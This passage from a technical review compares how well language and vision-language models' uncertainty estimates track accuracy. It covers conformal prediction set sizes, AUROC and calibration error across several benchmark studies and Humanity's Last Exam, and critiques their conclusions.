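| Summaries: InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 9.7 points | 4.47 / 3.92 | 4.43 / 3.93 | 3.69 / 3.77 |
| Exams: Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 9.6 points | 3.26 / 3.20 | 2.82 / 3.05 | 2.78 / 3.45 |

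Without the two added options, all four reversals disappear. The researchers report these figures in their appendix, but conclude there that the added options do not significantly affect the accuracy of the evaluation. That conclusion is fair for the average ranking, since the correlation over eleven models only moves from −0.97 to −0.99, but not for the examples behind the headline claim.

The dialogue example shows how the two added options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", affect set size. MPT-7B got 24.4% of the dialogue questions right, about what guessing among four options would yield. A guesser that ignores the added options has to keep each ordinary option 90% of the time, so its sets average 3.6 options, almost exactly MPT-7B's figure. InternLM-7B was much more accurate but gave the added options enough probability to enter its sets. On summaries, its sets averaged 4.47 options,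 even though only the four ordinary options could ever be correct.

The prediction set treats "I don't know" as one more candidate answer. A model that leans towards that option is arguably less certain, but the size of its set doesn't distinguish it from a model that leans towards a wrong answer.

The Qwen-14B example comes from the APS score. On event continuations, where the model was 91% accurate, it had the smallest LAC sets of any model, averaging 1.01 options. Its APS sets averaged 3.03 options and contained the right answer 99.2% of the time, compared with 2.22 options and 94.9% coverage for Yi-6B. Qwen-14B's APS sets were larger partly because their coverage was higher. Set sizes are comparable only at equal coverage, and averaging LAC with APS, which Ye and colleagues did to guard against the quirks of either score, brings unequal coverage into the comparison.

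Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, provides better evidence that more accurate models can be more uncertain. With the same prompt format as their base versions, the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B were more accurate but had larger prediction sets. The same was true of the Falcon models and DeepSeek-7B. These comparisons within model families suggest that tuning can improve a model's top choice while making its probabilities less useful for ruling out other answers.

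Temperature scaling largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' tuned models, but it might not shrink the larger prediction sets seen here. When Ye and colleagues varied one model's temperature from 0.2 to 10, its set sizes stayed fairly stable, so a change in how sharp the probabilities are is unlikely to explain the larger sets.

More accurate models also had smaller prediction sets outside the main comparison. On MMLU, the researchers estimated the probabilities of closed models by asking each question 50 times. GPT-4 was 82% accurate and its sets averaged 1.65 options, while GPT-3.5 was 63% accurate and averaged 3.05. The researchers also tested seven open models on TriviaQA with free-text answers, treating 20 sampled answers per question as the options. The rank correlation between accuracy and set size was −0.93, but the 90% coverage guarantee does not apply in this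 test because the right answer may not be among the 20. Coverage was 77% for the weakest model and 89% for the strongest, so the set sizes are not strictly comparable.

### Set size within one model

Ye and colleagues also checked whether a single model was wrong more often when its prediction sets were larger. They used the exam questions and InternLM-7B, the source of their main counterexample. They grouped the questions by prediction-set size and computed the accuracy of the model's top choice in each group.

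| Set size | Accuracy, LAC | Accuracy, APS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 2 | 60% | 82% | 71% |
| 3 | 41% | 64% | 52% |
| 4 | 40% | 42% | 41% |
| 5 | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| 6 | 13% | no such sets | 13% |

Accuracy falls with each increase in set size. InternLM-7B answered 48% of these questions correctly overall, so a user who saw only the set sizes could identify some answers that were much more likely than that to be right and others that were much less likely. This is direct evidence for the within-model claim, from a model whose average uncertainty seemed not to match its accuracy. The built-in link between accuracy and average set size does not explain the pattern, because all the questions share one threshold and the sets differ only in the model's own probabilities.

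The researchers don't report how many questions fell into each group, so readers can't calculate an AUROC from the table. If nearly all the sets had three or four options, the estimate would separate few correct answers from incorrect ones, despite the steep decline from 87% to 13%.

### Ten vision-language models with similar accuracy

Kostumov and colleagues applied the same design to VLMs. They used five sets of questions about images: MMBench and SEEDBench, which test many kinds of perception and reasoning; ScienceQA; AI2D, which uses school diagrams; and OODCV, a counting task with unusual photographs. They standardized every question to four options, then added the same two decoys, "I don't know" and "None of the above". The study covers more than 20 models, but its main table has only ten, with language components of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. The last column below is the share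 of questions on which the model chose a decoy.

| Model | Accuracy | Set size | Decoy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 72.9% | 2.36 | 0.84% |
| Monkey-Chat | 71.3% | 2.93 | 3.51% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 70.8% | 2.41 | 0.80% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL | 70.1% | 2.69 | 6.04% |
| Yi-VL-6B | 68.2% | 2.57 | 2.16% |
| CogAgent-VQA | 67.3% | 2.52 | 0.75% |
| MobileVLM V2 7B | 67.0% | 2.79 | 3.05% |
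| MoE-LLaVA-Phi2 | 67.0% | 2.55 | 0.84% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 65.6% | 2.65 | 1.43% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 62.7% | 3.07 | 8.54% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and set size is −0.43, much weaker than in the language benchmark. With only ten models, a coefficient needs a magnitude above about 0.65 to differ reliably from zero, and the true correlation could plausibly be anything from strongly negative to slightly positive.

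The researchers' main example is Monkey-Chat, which ranks second by accuracy but ninth by set size. Without it, the correlation is −0.68. A conclusion about VLMs in general shouldn't depend so heavily on one model, although a model shouldn't be excluded just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

The relation is also stronger within individual datasets than in the averages. The coefficient is −0.88 on SEEDBench, −0.84 on OODCV, −0.63 on ScienceQA, −0.44 on MMBench and −0.39 on AI2D. Averaging can combine datasets on which a model is strong and produces small prediction sets with others on which it is weak and produces large ones.

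The decoys seem to explain much of the remaining disagreement. Across the ten models, set size has a rank correlation of +0.89 with the share of questions on which the model chose a decoy. That share correlates only weakly with accuracy (−0.21). Monkey-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2-VL, two accurate models with large sets, chose decoys more often than most. This is a correlation over only ten models, and Kostumov and colleagues did not repeat their test without the decoys. Still, it fits what happened to the reversals in the language benchmark when the two additions were removed.

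In the same study, LLaVA-v1.6-34B was considerably more accurate than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions and, as expected, had much smaller prediction sets. Yi-VL also became more accurate and produced smaller sets as it grew from 6 to 34 billion parameters. Neither 34-billion-parameter model appears in the main table. In the MobileVLM family, however, accuracy rose with size but set sizes hardly changed.

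### A low calibration error with large sets

Kostumov and colleagues also computed the expected calibration error (ECE) and found that it didn't track the size of the prediction sets. Qwen-VL-Chat had the lowest ECE of the ten models, at 3.5%, but the largest sets. They took this as a reason to distrust ECE.

The two results are compatible, though. Qwen-VL-Chat was the least accurate model. If its confidence were similarly low, its ECE would be low, but it would still need large sets to include the right answer 90% of the time. ECE measures how closely the model's confidence matched its accuracy before conformal prediction, whereas set size measures how many options remain after the threshold has compensated for any miscalibration.

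The study's combined score, "uncertainty-aware accuracy", is accuracy divided by set size and multiplied by the square root of the number of options. Since set size already depends on accuracy, the score partly counts accuracy twice. It can also exceed 100%, as it did for MoE-LLaVA-Phi2 on the counting task.

### Sixteen newer models and the opposite headline

Azad and colleagues tested 18 VLMs on six datasets. Two were ScienceQA and AI2D, and the others covered university-level questions (MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro), visual mathematics (MathVision) and medical images (WorldMedQA-V). Besides LAC and APS, they used a margin score, defined as the gap between the two highest probabilities. The printed formula gives every option of a question the same score and so can't select among them, so the experiments must have used another version.

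The table shows nine of the 16 models with full results. Accuracy and set size are averaged over the six datasets. The entropy column measures how widely each model spread its probability, regardless of which answer is correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Set size | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 56.8% | 3.7 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.2% | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 55.5% | 4.1 | 0.79 |
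| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 4.3 | 0.50 |
| Pixtral 12B | 48.5% | 4.1 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 43.0% | 4.3 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 32.4% | 4.9 | 1.28 |

Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and set size is −0.93. Azad and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.75, which may be weaker because it mixes datasets with different numbers of options.

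The remaining two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, do not expose token probabilities, so the researchers asked them to state a likelihood for each option. They checked this substitute on GPT-4o mini, where its Pearson correlation with the real probabilities averaged 0.29 over five datasets and was only 0.04 on MMMU-Pro. The results table for the substitute also gives Claude Haiku 4.5 the same set size on all six datasets, and does the same for GPT-4o mini. Six separate tests are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so these rows are probably an error and add nothing to the evidence from the other 16 models.

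Prediction sets were largest on the hardest benchmarks. They averaged 2.3 options on ScienceQA, where the models got 74% of questions right, 4.7 on MathVision (25% right), and 8.4 on MMMU-Pro (21% right). MMMU-Pro questions have up to ten options, which inflates its average, but MMMU-Pro and MathVision still had the largest sets as a share of the available options.

Azad and colleagues describe the large prediction sets on mathematics and reasoning as "poorer uncertainty performance". But a model that gets only a quarter of the questions right should be uncertain, and smaller sets would have left out the right answer more often. It is more worrying when coverage falls below the target, as with Molmo 7B, whose sets contained the right answer on only 86% of the MathVision questions.

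### Why three similar tests got different headlines

The table gives the three studies' rank correlations for each scoring function. The combined column uses the average that each study treats as its main result.

| Study | Models | Accuracy range | Combined | LAC only | APS only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 11 | 24.8–74.0% | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.90 |
| Kostumov and colleagues | 10 | 62.7–72.9% | −0.43 | −0.66 | −0.24 |
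| Azad and colleagues | 16 | 32.4–56.8% | −0.93 | −0.96 | −0.78 |

The language benchmark and the newer VLM benchmark word their conclusions differently, but they found nearly the same relation: more accurate models generally have smaller prediction sets. Ye and colleagues asked whether the ranking by set size ever departs from the ranking by accuracy, and they found a handful of exceptions, while Azad and colleagues asked about the general trend. Ye and colleagues' headline therefore doesn't mean that accuracy and uncertainty are unrelated.

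The scoring function explains some of the differences in how strongly accuracy and uncertainty are related. In all three studies, the relation is weaker under APS than under LAC, as expected if APS adds extra answers to the prediction sets of confident models. But the choice of scoring function cannot explain why Kostumov and colleagues' result is weaker under both scores.

Their models were also close in accuracy, with only 10 points between best and worst and eight of the ten within six points of each other. When models are this close, small quirks can change their order. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found this with VLMs when it compared 15 variants of one model, LLaVA, by their average token-probability scores. The strength of the rank correlation between these scores and accuracy was 0.98 on a test of reading text in images, where the variants' accuracy differed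 by more than 20 points, but only 0.26 on AI2D, where it differed by 4 points.

A narrow range of accuracy makes the rankings by set size and accuracy more likely to disagree, but does not guarantee it. The six best models in the language benchmark are within 14 points of each other in accuracy, and the two rankings match exactly. Nine of the newer VLMs are within 9 points, and the correlation among them is still −0.77. The weak result therefore probably also reflects the decoys and the particular models in the table. It is evidence that set size and accuracy can rank similar VLMs differently, but poor evidence that they are unrelated across VLMs in general.

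### How much of the relation is built in

Entropy offers a fairer test than set size because it is calculated without the right answers, so nothing ties it to accuracy in advance. Across the 16 models Azad and colleagues tested, the rank correlation with accuracy is −0.61 for entropy and −0.93 for set size. More accurate models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer options, but this relationship is much weaker than the one between accuracy and set size.

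Tu and colleagues found a somewhat stronger relationship in 30 VLMs from different families. They wanted to rank models for users who have no labeled answers, so they too relied on uncertainty alone. The absolute rank correlation between the average token-probability score and accuracy averaged 0.78 across eight benchmarks, ranging from 0.56 on MMMU to 0.93 on questions about scanned documents.

Gemma 3 4B had the third-lowest entropy of the 16 models, at 0.18, but got only 42% of the questions right. Azad and colleagues describe low entropy as better calibration and rank the Gemma family first on it, but a model that is nearly always confident and usually wrong is badly overconfident. Conformal prediction corrected for this by using the calibration questions to measure how often confident answers were wrong. It gave the model large sets, averaging 4.6 options, which indicated uncertainty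 that the raw probabilities did not.

The strong correlations with set size therefore support a modest version of the across-model claim: after calibration on questions with known answers, more accurate models need fewer options to include the right answer. Azad and colleagues make a stronger claim about the quality of the estimates, that "models that know more also know better what they don't know". A smaller average set does not establish this, since higher accuracy would shrink the sets even if the model were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Testing it requires comparing each model's AUROC with its accuracy, as a study of eighty language models on a single exam does.

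## Eighty language models on one exam: accuracy against quality of uncertainty

Tao and colleagues measured AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) in eighty models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. They tested every model on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects and up to ten options per question. They conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates, and this is true of some models. But their full results also show a strong trend toward more reliable estimates in more accurate models for two of the three signals, and their leading counterexamples do not hold up well.

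### Three signals from one reply

The prompt asked the model for a short step-by-step explanation, the letter of the chosen option and a confidence from 0 to 100. It also told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. All three signals came from the same reply.

The first uncertainty estimate was the number the model stated, and the second was the length-corrected token-probability score, computed over the whole reply. The option letter therefore counted no more than any single word of the explanation, so a model that gave B and C similar probabilities could still be scored as certain if the wording of its explanation was predictable.

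For the third signal, the researchers deleted the stated number and gave the question and the rest of the reply to a judge, Llama 4 Maverick. The judge rated how certain the wording sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked examples in its prompt, an answer opening with "I think" scored 0.8 and a refusal scored 0.

The researchers dropped replies that did not fit the format, on average 17% of the data. They dropped up to 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working first, often ran out of space before giving an answer. This probably happened more often on hard questions, in which case their published accuracies are too high.

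### The counterexamples in the text and in the tables

Tao and colleagues name GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B as accurate models with poor token-probability scores. By contrast, they describe Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode as only 67% accurate but among the best on all three signals. The results tables in the appendix do not match this account.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated number |
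|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 88.0% | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.2% | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Qwen3-235B is one of the most accurate models in the study, at 88%, and its good uncertainty estimates fit the trend. The paper also gives a lower accuracy for it and doesn't explain the gap. The two figures would agree if about a quarter of the model's replies were unusable and the lower figure counted them as errors. GPT-4.1 has one of the lowest token-probability ECEs of any model, but its AUROC on that signal is middling. The two Llama models do fit the complaint.

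Phi-4-reasoning is a better counterexample, though the discussion of accurate models omits it. It answered 91.5% of its usable questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.58 for the stated number, 0.64 for token probability and 0.60 for hedging words. Its ECE for hedging words was only 0.06 because its confidence was high and most of its answers were right, but that confidence did little to separate correct answers from errors.

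### The trend across models

The paper doesn't give a correlation between accuracy and AUROC, but one can be calculated from its tables. Across 69 of the models, excluding quantised copies, the Pearson correlation is 0.85 for stated numerical confidence, 0.72 for token probability (using the 59 models with usable probabilities), and −0.01 for hedging words. Twenty-two of the 69 are versions of Qwen3, so this is weaker evidence than 69 unrelated models would give. Averages by level of accuracy show the same pattern.

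| Accuracy | Models | ECE, stated number | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 17 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 50–75% | 34 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Above 75% | 18 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Weak models' stated numbers rank their answers barely better than chance, while those of strong models do so moderately well. Among the 18 most accurate models, however, accuracy is no longer a useful guide to how well the stated number ranks answers. The correlation between the two is −0.37, or +0.22 without Phi-4-reasoning, and with so few models neither differs reliably from zero. "High accuracy does not guarantee reliable uncertainty" is therefore fair advice to someone choosing between two leading models, but it does not accurately describe the field as a whole.

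Stronger models have lower ECE mostly because they are more accurate, while their average confidence hardly changes. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the average confidence. For stated confidence, this sum lies between 85% and 99% in 66 of the 69 models, although their accuracy ranges from 15% to 92%. Gemma 2B, for example, got 15% of its answers right but stated about 91% confidence on average. If confidence hardly changes with accuracy, models would be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found this pattern.

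### Why hedging words behave differently

Tao and colleagues recommend hedging words because they beat the other two signals by roughly 10% on average in both ECE and AUROC. In the table above, the AUROC advantage of hedging words over the stated number is nearly 0.2 among the weakest models and disappears among models with more than 75% accuracy.

Small models scored suspiciously well, so the researchers examined their replies. These models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of certainty. The judge rated such replies as uncertain, and many were wrong. The scores therefore partly reflected bad formatting, which predicts errors in a small model but is little evidence of whether its wording conveys doubt.

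The judge's ratings may also have depended on whether the answers were correct. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, was given both the question and the explanation, and it scored 79% on this exam itself, so a plainly mistaken explanation could have lowered its rating regardless of the wording. The paper's only check on the judge doesn't address this, because it used sentences that contain no exam answers, such as "Laura believes it is unlikely that their boss owns a blue car". The check covered 13 hedging phrases and confirmed that the judge gave stronger phrases higher probabilities.

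For hedging words, Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation across models between ECE and AUROC. This follows from the pattern above, since ECE falls as accuracy rises while AUROC stays flat. They describe the correlation as generally low for the other signals too, but for the stated number, both measures clearly improve from one accuracy band to the next.

### Size

The Qwen3 family allows a cleaner test of the effect of model size, because its models had similar training. These are the AUROCs with reasoning mode off. The last column comes from an appendix experiment in which the researchers asked each question ten more times and counted how often the new answers contradicted the original.

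| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probability | Hedging words | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 1.7B | 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 4B | 53% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 8B | 59% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 14B | 63% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 32B | 70% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The confidence that models state as a number becomes a better guide to correctness up to about 8 billion parameters, then levels off. Agreement between repeated answers keeps improving, and at 32 billion parameters it is well ahead of any estimate from a single reply. Tao and colleagues call the AUROC gain from agreement relatively marginal, a description that fits the middle of the table better than the bottom row.

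Uncertainty estimates may improve less with size in vision-language models. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared twelve such models and found that larger and newer versions were more accurate but had nearly the same AUROC. Average AUROC ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models, compared with 0.59 to 0.74 across estimation methods.

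Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, made little difference to Qwen3. The changes were typically within 5%, and some were improvements.

### Post-training

Tao and colleagues say that post-training, which includes instruction tuning, consistently improved both ECE and AUROC for all three signals. In their tables, both measures did improve for the stated number. For token probability, AUROC rose in five of six Qwen3 pairs (from 0.56 to 0.73 for the 30-billion-parameter model), but ECE got worse in all six.

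Other studies also find that post-training damages calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, each before and after post-training. They read the probabilities of the option letters directly. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1 points, and putting the question in chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. The increase varied widely between models. With both post-training and chat format, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

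The type of post-training affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three models built on Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better, was significantly miscalibrated.

These results can all be true because post-training can push a model's probabilities towards certainty, which worsens calibration, while preserving or even improving how well they rank its answers. The conflict is sharper for confidence that models state as a number, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found worse calibration after post-training. They asked models how confident they were in each of the four options, three of which were wrong, so a model that readily endorsed any answer scored much worse. Tao and colleagues asked only about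 the answer the model had chosen.

### Reasoning mode

Eight Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. When they used one, AUROC rose by an average of 0.13 for token probability, 0.06 for stated numerical confidence and 0.03 for hedging words. The accuracy of the usable replies also rose for every model, by 14 to 30 percentage points, although Tao and colleagues describe the AUROC gain as one that did not need higher accuracy.

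A fairer comparison holds accuracy fixed. Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning and Qwen3-32B without it both got about 70% right. The small reasoning model had a higher AUROC for token probability (0.79 against 0.69) and hedging words (0.76 against 0.71). The two models had the same AUROC for the stated number, and the small model had a worse ECE on all three signals. This suggests that reasoning helps some signals separate right answers from wrong ones beyond what accuracy alone explains, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models with different numbers of dropped replies.

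Reasoning does not always improve uncertainty estimates. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models were well calibrated on maths when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten methods for predicting errors from the reasoning of six open models, on MMLU-Pro and five other test sets. Most of the methods used classifiers trained on labelled examples. The best average AUROC was 0.67, and a different method had the best ECE (0.15).

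### One model on the same questions

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, tested a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on all 12,032 questions. Sun computed the entropy of the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. With ten options, entropy can range from 0 to 2.303 nats. The model got 60.7% of the questions right, and its entropy was clearly higher on wrong answers, with a mean of 1.567 nats compared with 0.844 on right ones.

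The scores varied widely around those means, with standard deviations of 0.763 and 0.512. If both groups were roughly normal, the AUROC would be Φ(0.722 ÷ √(0.763² + 0.512²)), or about 0.78. Sun also classed an answer as confident if its entropy was at most 0.8 and its top letter had a probability of at least 0.6. Of the 4,685 confident answers, 89% were right, compared with 43% of the other 7,347.

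The history and law results call for caution. The model first scored only 14% on history and 16% on law, hardly better than guessing among ten options, but reached 75% and 66% after a second attempt at the uncertain questions. The low first scores seem more likely to come from a fault in how the answers were elicited or recorded than from a lack of knowledge. The overall result holds without these subjects, as about 49% of the remaining uncertain answers were right, still far below 89%.

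The values reported as entropy are probably negative log-probabilities of the chosen letter. On right answers, their mean and standard deviation match those of the correct letter's negative log-probability to six decimal places, which would almost never happen with entropies. The chosen letter's negative log-probability is still a legitimate token-probability score, and it is more direct than an average over a whole explanation.

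Sun ran three more models with looser thresholds, counting entropy above 1.3 or a top probability below 0.4 as uncertain. The results show why a pattern that is clear within one model can be unclear across several.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean entropy | Right when uncertain | Right when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61% | 1.13 | 43% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 0.25 | 32% | 88% |
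| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 1.29 | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81% | 1.42 | 78% | 88% |

The most accurate model has the highest entropy. Differences in training and answer format can raise or lower all of a model's entropy scores without changing how its answers rank against each other. An entropy of 1.2 signals a possible error for DeepSeek in reasoning mode but is below average for Qwen3 235B. A threshold tuned on one model therefore needs adjustment before it is used on another.

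The last two columns show that the models also differ in how well the uncertainty signal separates correct answers from wrong ones. The DeepSeek models' uncertain answers were much less accurate than their confident ones, whereas for Qwen3 30B the gap was only 7 points. This contrast supports the warning that more accurate models don't always have better uncertainty estimates, and it is firmer evidence than the GPT-4.1 example.

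### Newer models

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten newer models on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using only the confidence the models stated. More confident answers were generally more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5, which was right 87% of the time, was the best calibrated, while several other models were strongly overconfident. The study reports ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC, so it cannot show whether the more accurate models were also better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

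*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured AUROC for the stated confidence of 33 models on 1,500 questions from the older MMLU. At the extremes, higher accuracy went with higher AUROC. Gemma 3 1B had the lowest accuracy (39%) and the lowest AUROC (0.50), while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC (0.81) and tied with Gemini 3 Flash for the highest accuracy (95%). But no Gemini model had an AUROC above 0.77, and GPT-5.4 reached only 0.65, well below OpenAI's smaller open model GPT-oss-20B at 0.79.

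Cacioli's results by subject contradict the earlier study. Tao and colleagues found AUROC more than 10% higher on what they called reasoning subjects (maths, physics, biology and health) than on law, history, philosophy and psychology. In Cacioli's data, average AUROC was lowest in formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66, and highest in applied and professional subjects, at 0.75. One likely cause is the difference in prompts. Tao and colleagues asked for step-by-step working, which gives a model a chance to detect calculation errors, while Cacioli asked for just an answer and a number.

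Cacioli also examined how AUROC improves between model generations, by following the questions an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly, but its confidence barely fell on the ones it still got wrong. AUROC rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5, which corrected only 35% of the older model's confident errors, but average confidence on the rest dropped from 89% to 81%. Greater accuracy can therefore raise AUROC by removing confident mistakes, without lowering the model's confidence in the mistakes that remain.

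## Confidence that models state: expert exam questions and medical cases

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests stated confidence on much harder questions than MMLU-Pro. Its 2,500 questions come from nearly 1,000 experts and cover subjects from category theory to hummingbird anatomy. About a quarter are multiple choice, the rest need a short exact answer, and 14% include an image. The published results list each model's accuracy and calibration error. In the first results, from early 2025, calibration errors ranged from 73 to 89 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Phan and colleagues concluded that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them. The errors have since fallen considerably, but much of the drop only reflects higher accuracy.

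### How the error arises

Models are prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference answer and extracts the confidence score. If the reply contains no score, o3-mini records 100, which treats the model as completely confident.

The exam uses a root-mean-square (RMS) error, a close relative of the expected calibration error (ECE). The difference is that it squares the gap in each group before averaging, then takes the root:

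RMS error = √( Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (accuracy in group − average confidence in group)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. A model's average confidence is therefore at most its accuracy plus its RMS error. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had an RMS error of 89 percentage points, so its average confidence was at most about 92%.

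A model that states high confidence on almost every question will have a very large calibration error on any test it mostly fails. In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024, *Overconfidence is Key*) gave several models 100 school maths problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both stated 99.8% confidence on average, so the difference in their calibration came entirely from accuracy. GPT-3.5 got 25% right and had an ECE of 75 points, while GPT-4 got 93% right and had an ECE of 7.

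### From 2025 to late 2026

The first five rows below are from the original *Humanity's Last Exam* paper, and the other three are from Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam as of late November 2026. The last column is the sum of accuracy and error.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
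| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |

The most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39. Across the 53 models with both figures, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and calibration error is −0.83. For 49 of them, the two figures add up to between 70 and 98, even though their accuracy ranges from 3% to 55%.

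Accuracy doesn't fully explain calibration error, however. Seven models got between 18% and 22% of the questions right, but their calibration errors ranged from 34 to 72. The models in second and third place were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but had errors of 20 and 51. The second-placed model's average confidence was at most about 67%, so a strong model can state much lower confidence on questions this hard. Comparisons between equally accurate models are the most informative part of the leaderboard because they show differences in stated confidence.

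A low calibration error will become easier to achieve as accuracy rises. In September 2026 the organisers launched a refined subset of 1,000 questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 80% of them correctly. A model with that accuracy could state 90% confidence in every answer and have a calibration error of only 10 percentage points.

### Questions that models had already failed

HLE's question selection also inflated the early errors. Contributors tested each question on several leading models before submitting it. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts went on to human review. The models used for this test included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, which are four of the eight models in the first results.

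Phan and colleagues acknowledge that selecting questions the test models got wrong partly explains the low accuracy. This selection also affects calibration. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 9,000 right, which is perfect calibration. On an exam built from the 1,000 it missed, it would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy, a calibration error of 90 percentage points. The 2025 figures for the four test models are therefore weak evidence of their calibration on ordinary questions. The effect should be weaker for later models, to the extent that they make different mistakes. Selection does not explain all overconfidence, since GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on school maths problems that nobody had chosen because it failed them.

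Some of the reference answers are wrong as well, so a model can give a right answer with high confidence and have it counted as a confident error. The organisers' audit estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. They approved 668, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They then tested seven models on the text questions whose wording or answer they had changed, before and after the repair. These are five of the seven:

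| Model | Accuracy, before → after | RMS error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14% → 48% | 79 → 44 |

The error fell by 29 to 42 points in all seven models, while the sum of accuracy and error changed by no more than about 3 points. This suggests the models stated much the same confidence as before, and the repairs caused more of their answers to be marked correct. The effect is smaller on the full exam, where GPT-5.2's error, for example, fell from 45 to 36. The repaired version may also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because Zhai and colleagues used answers from several models to help find and fix faulty questions.

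In the same study, the models' average stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions with faulty wording once the wording was fixed. This is limited evidence that stated confidence depends partly on whether a question makes sense and is not just a default figure.

### A huge error can hide a good ranking

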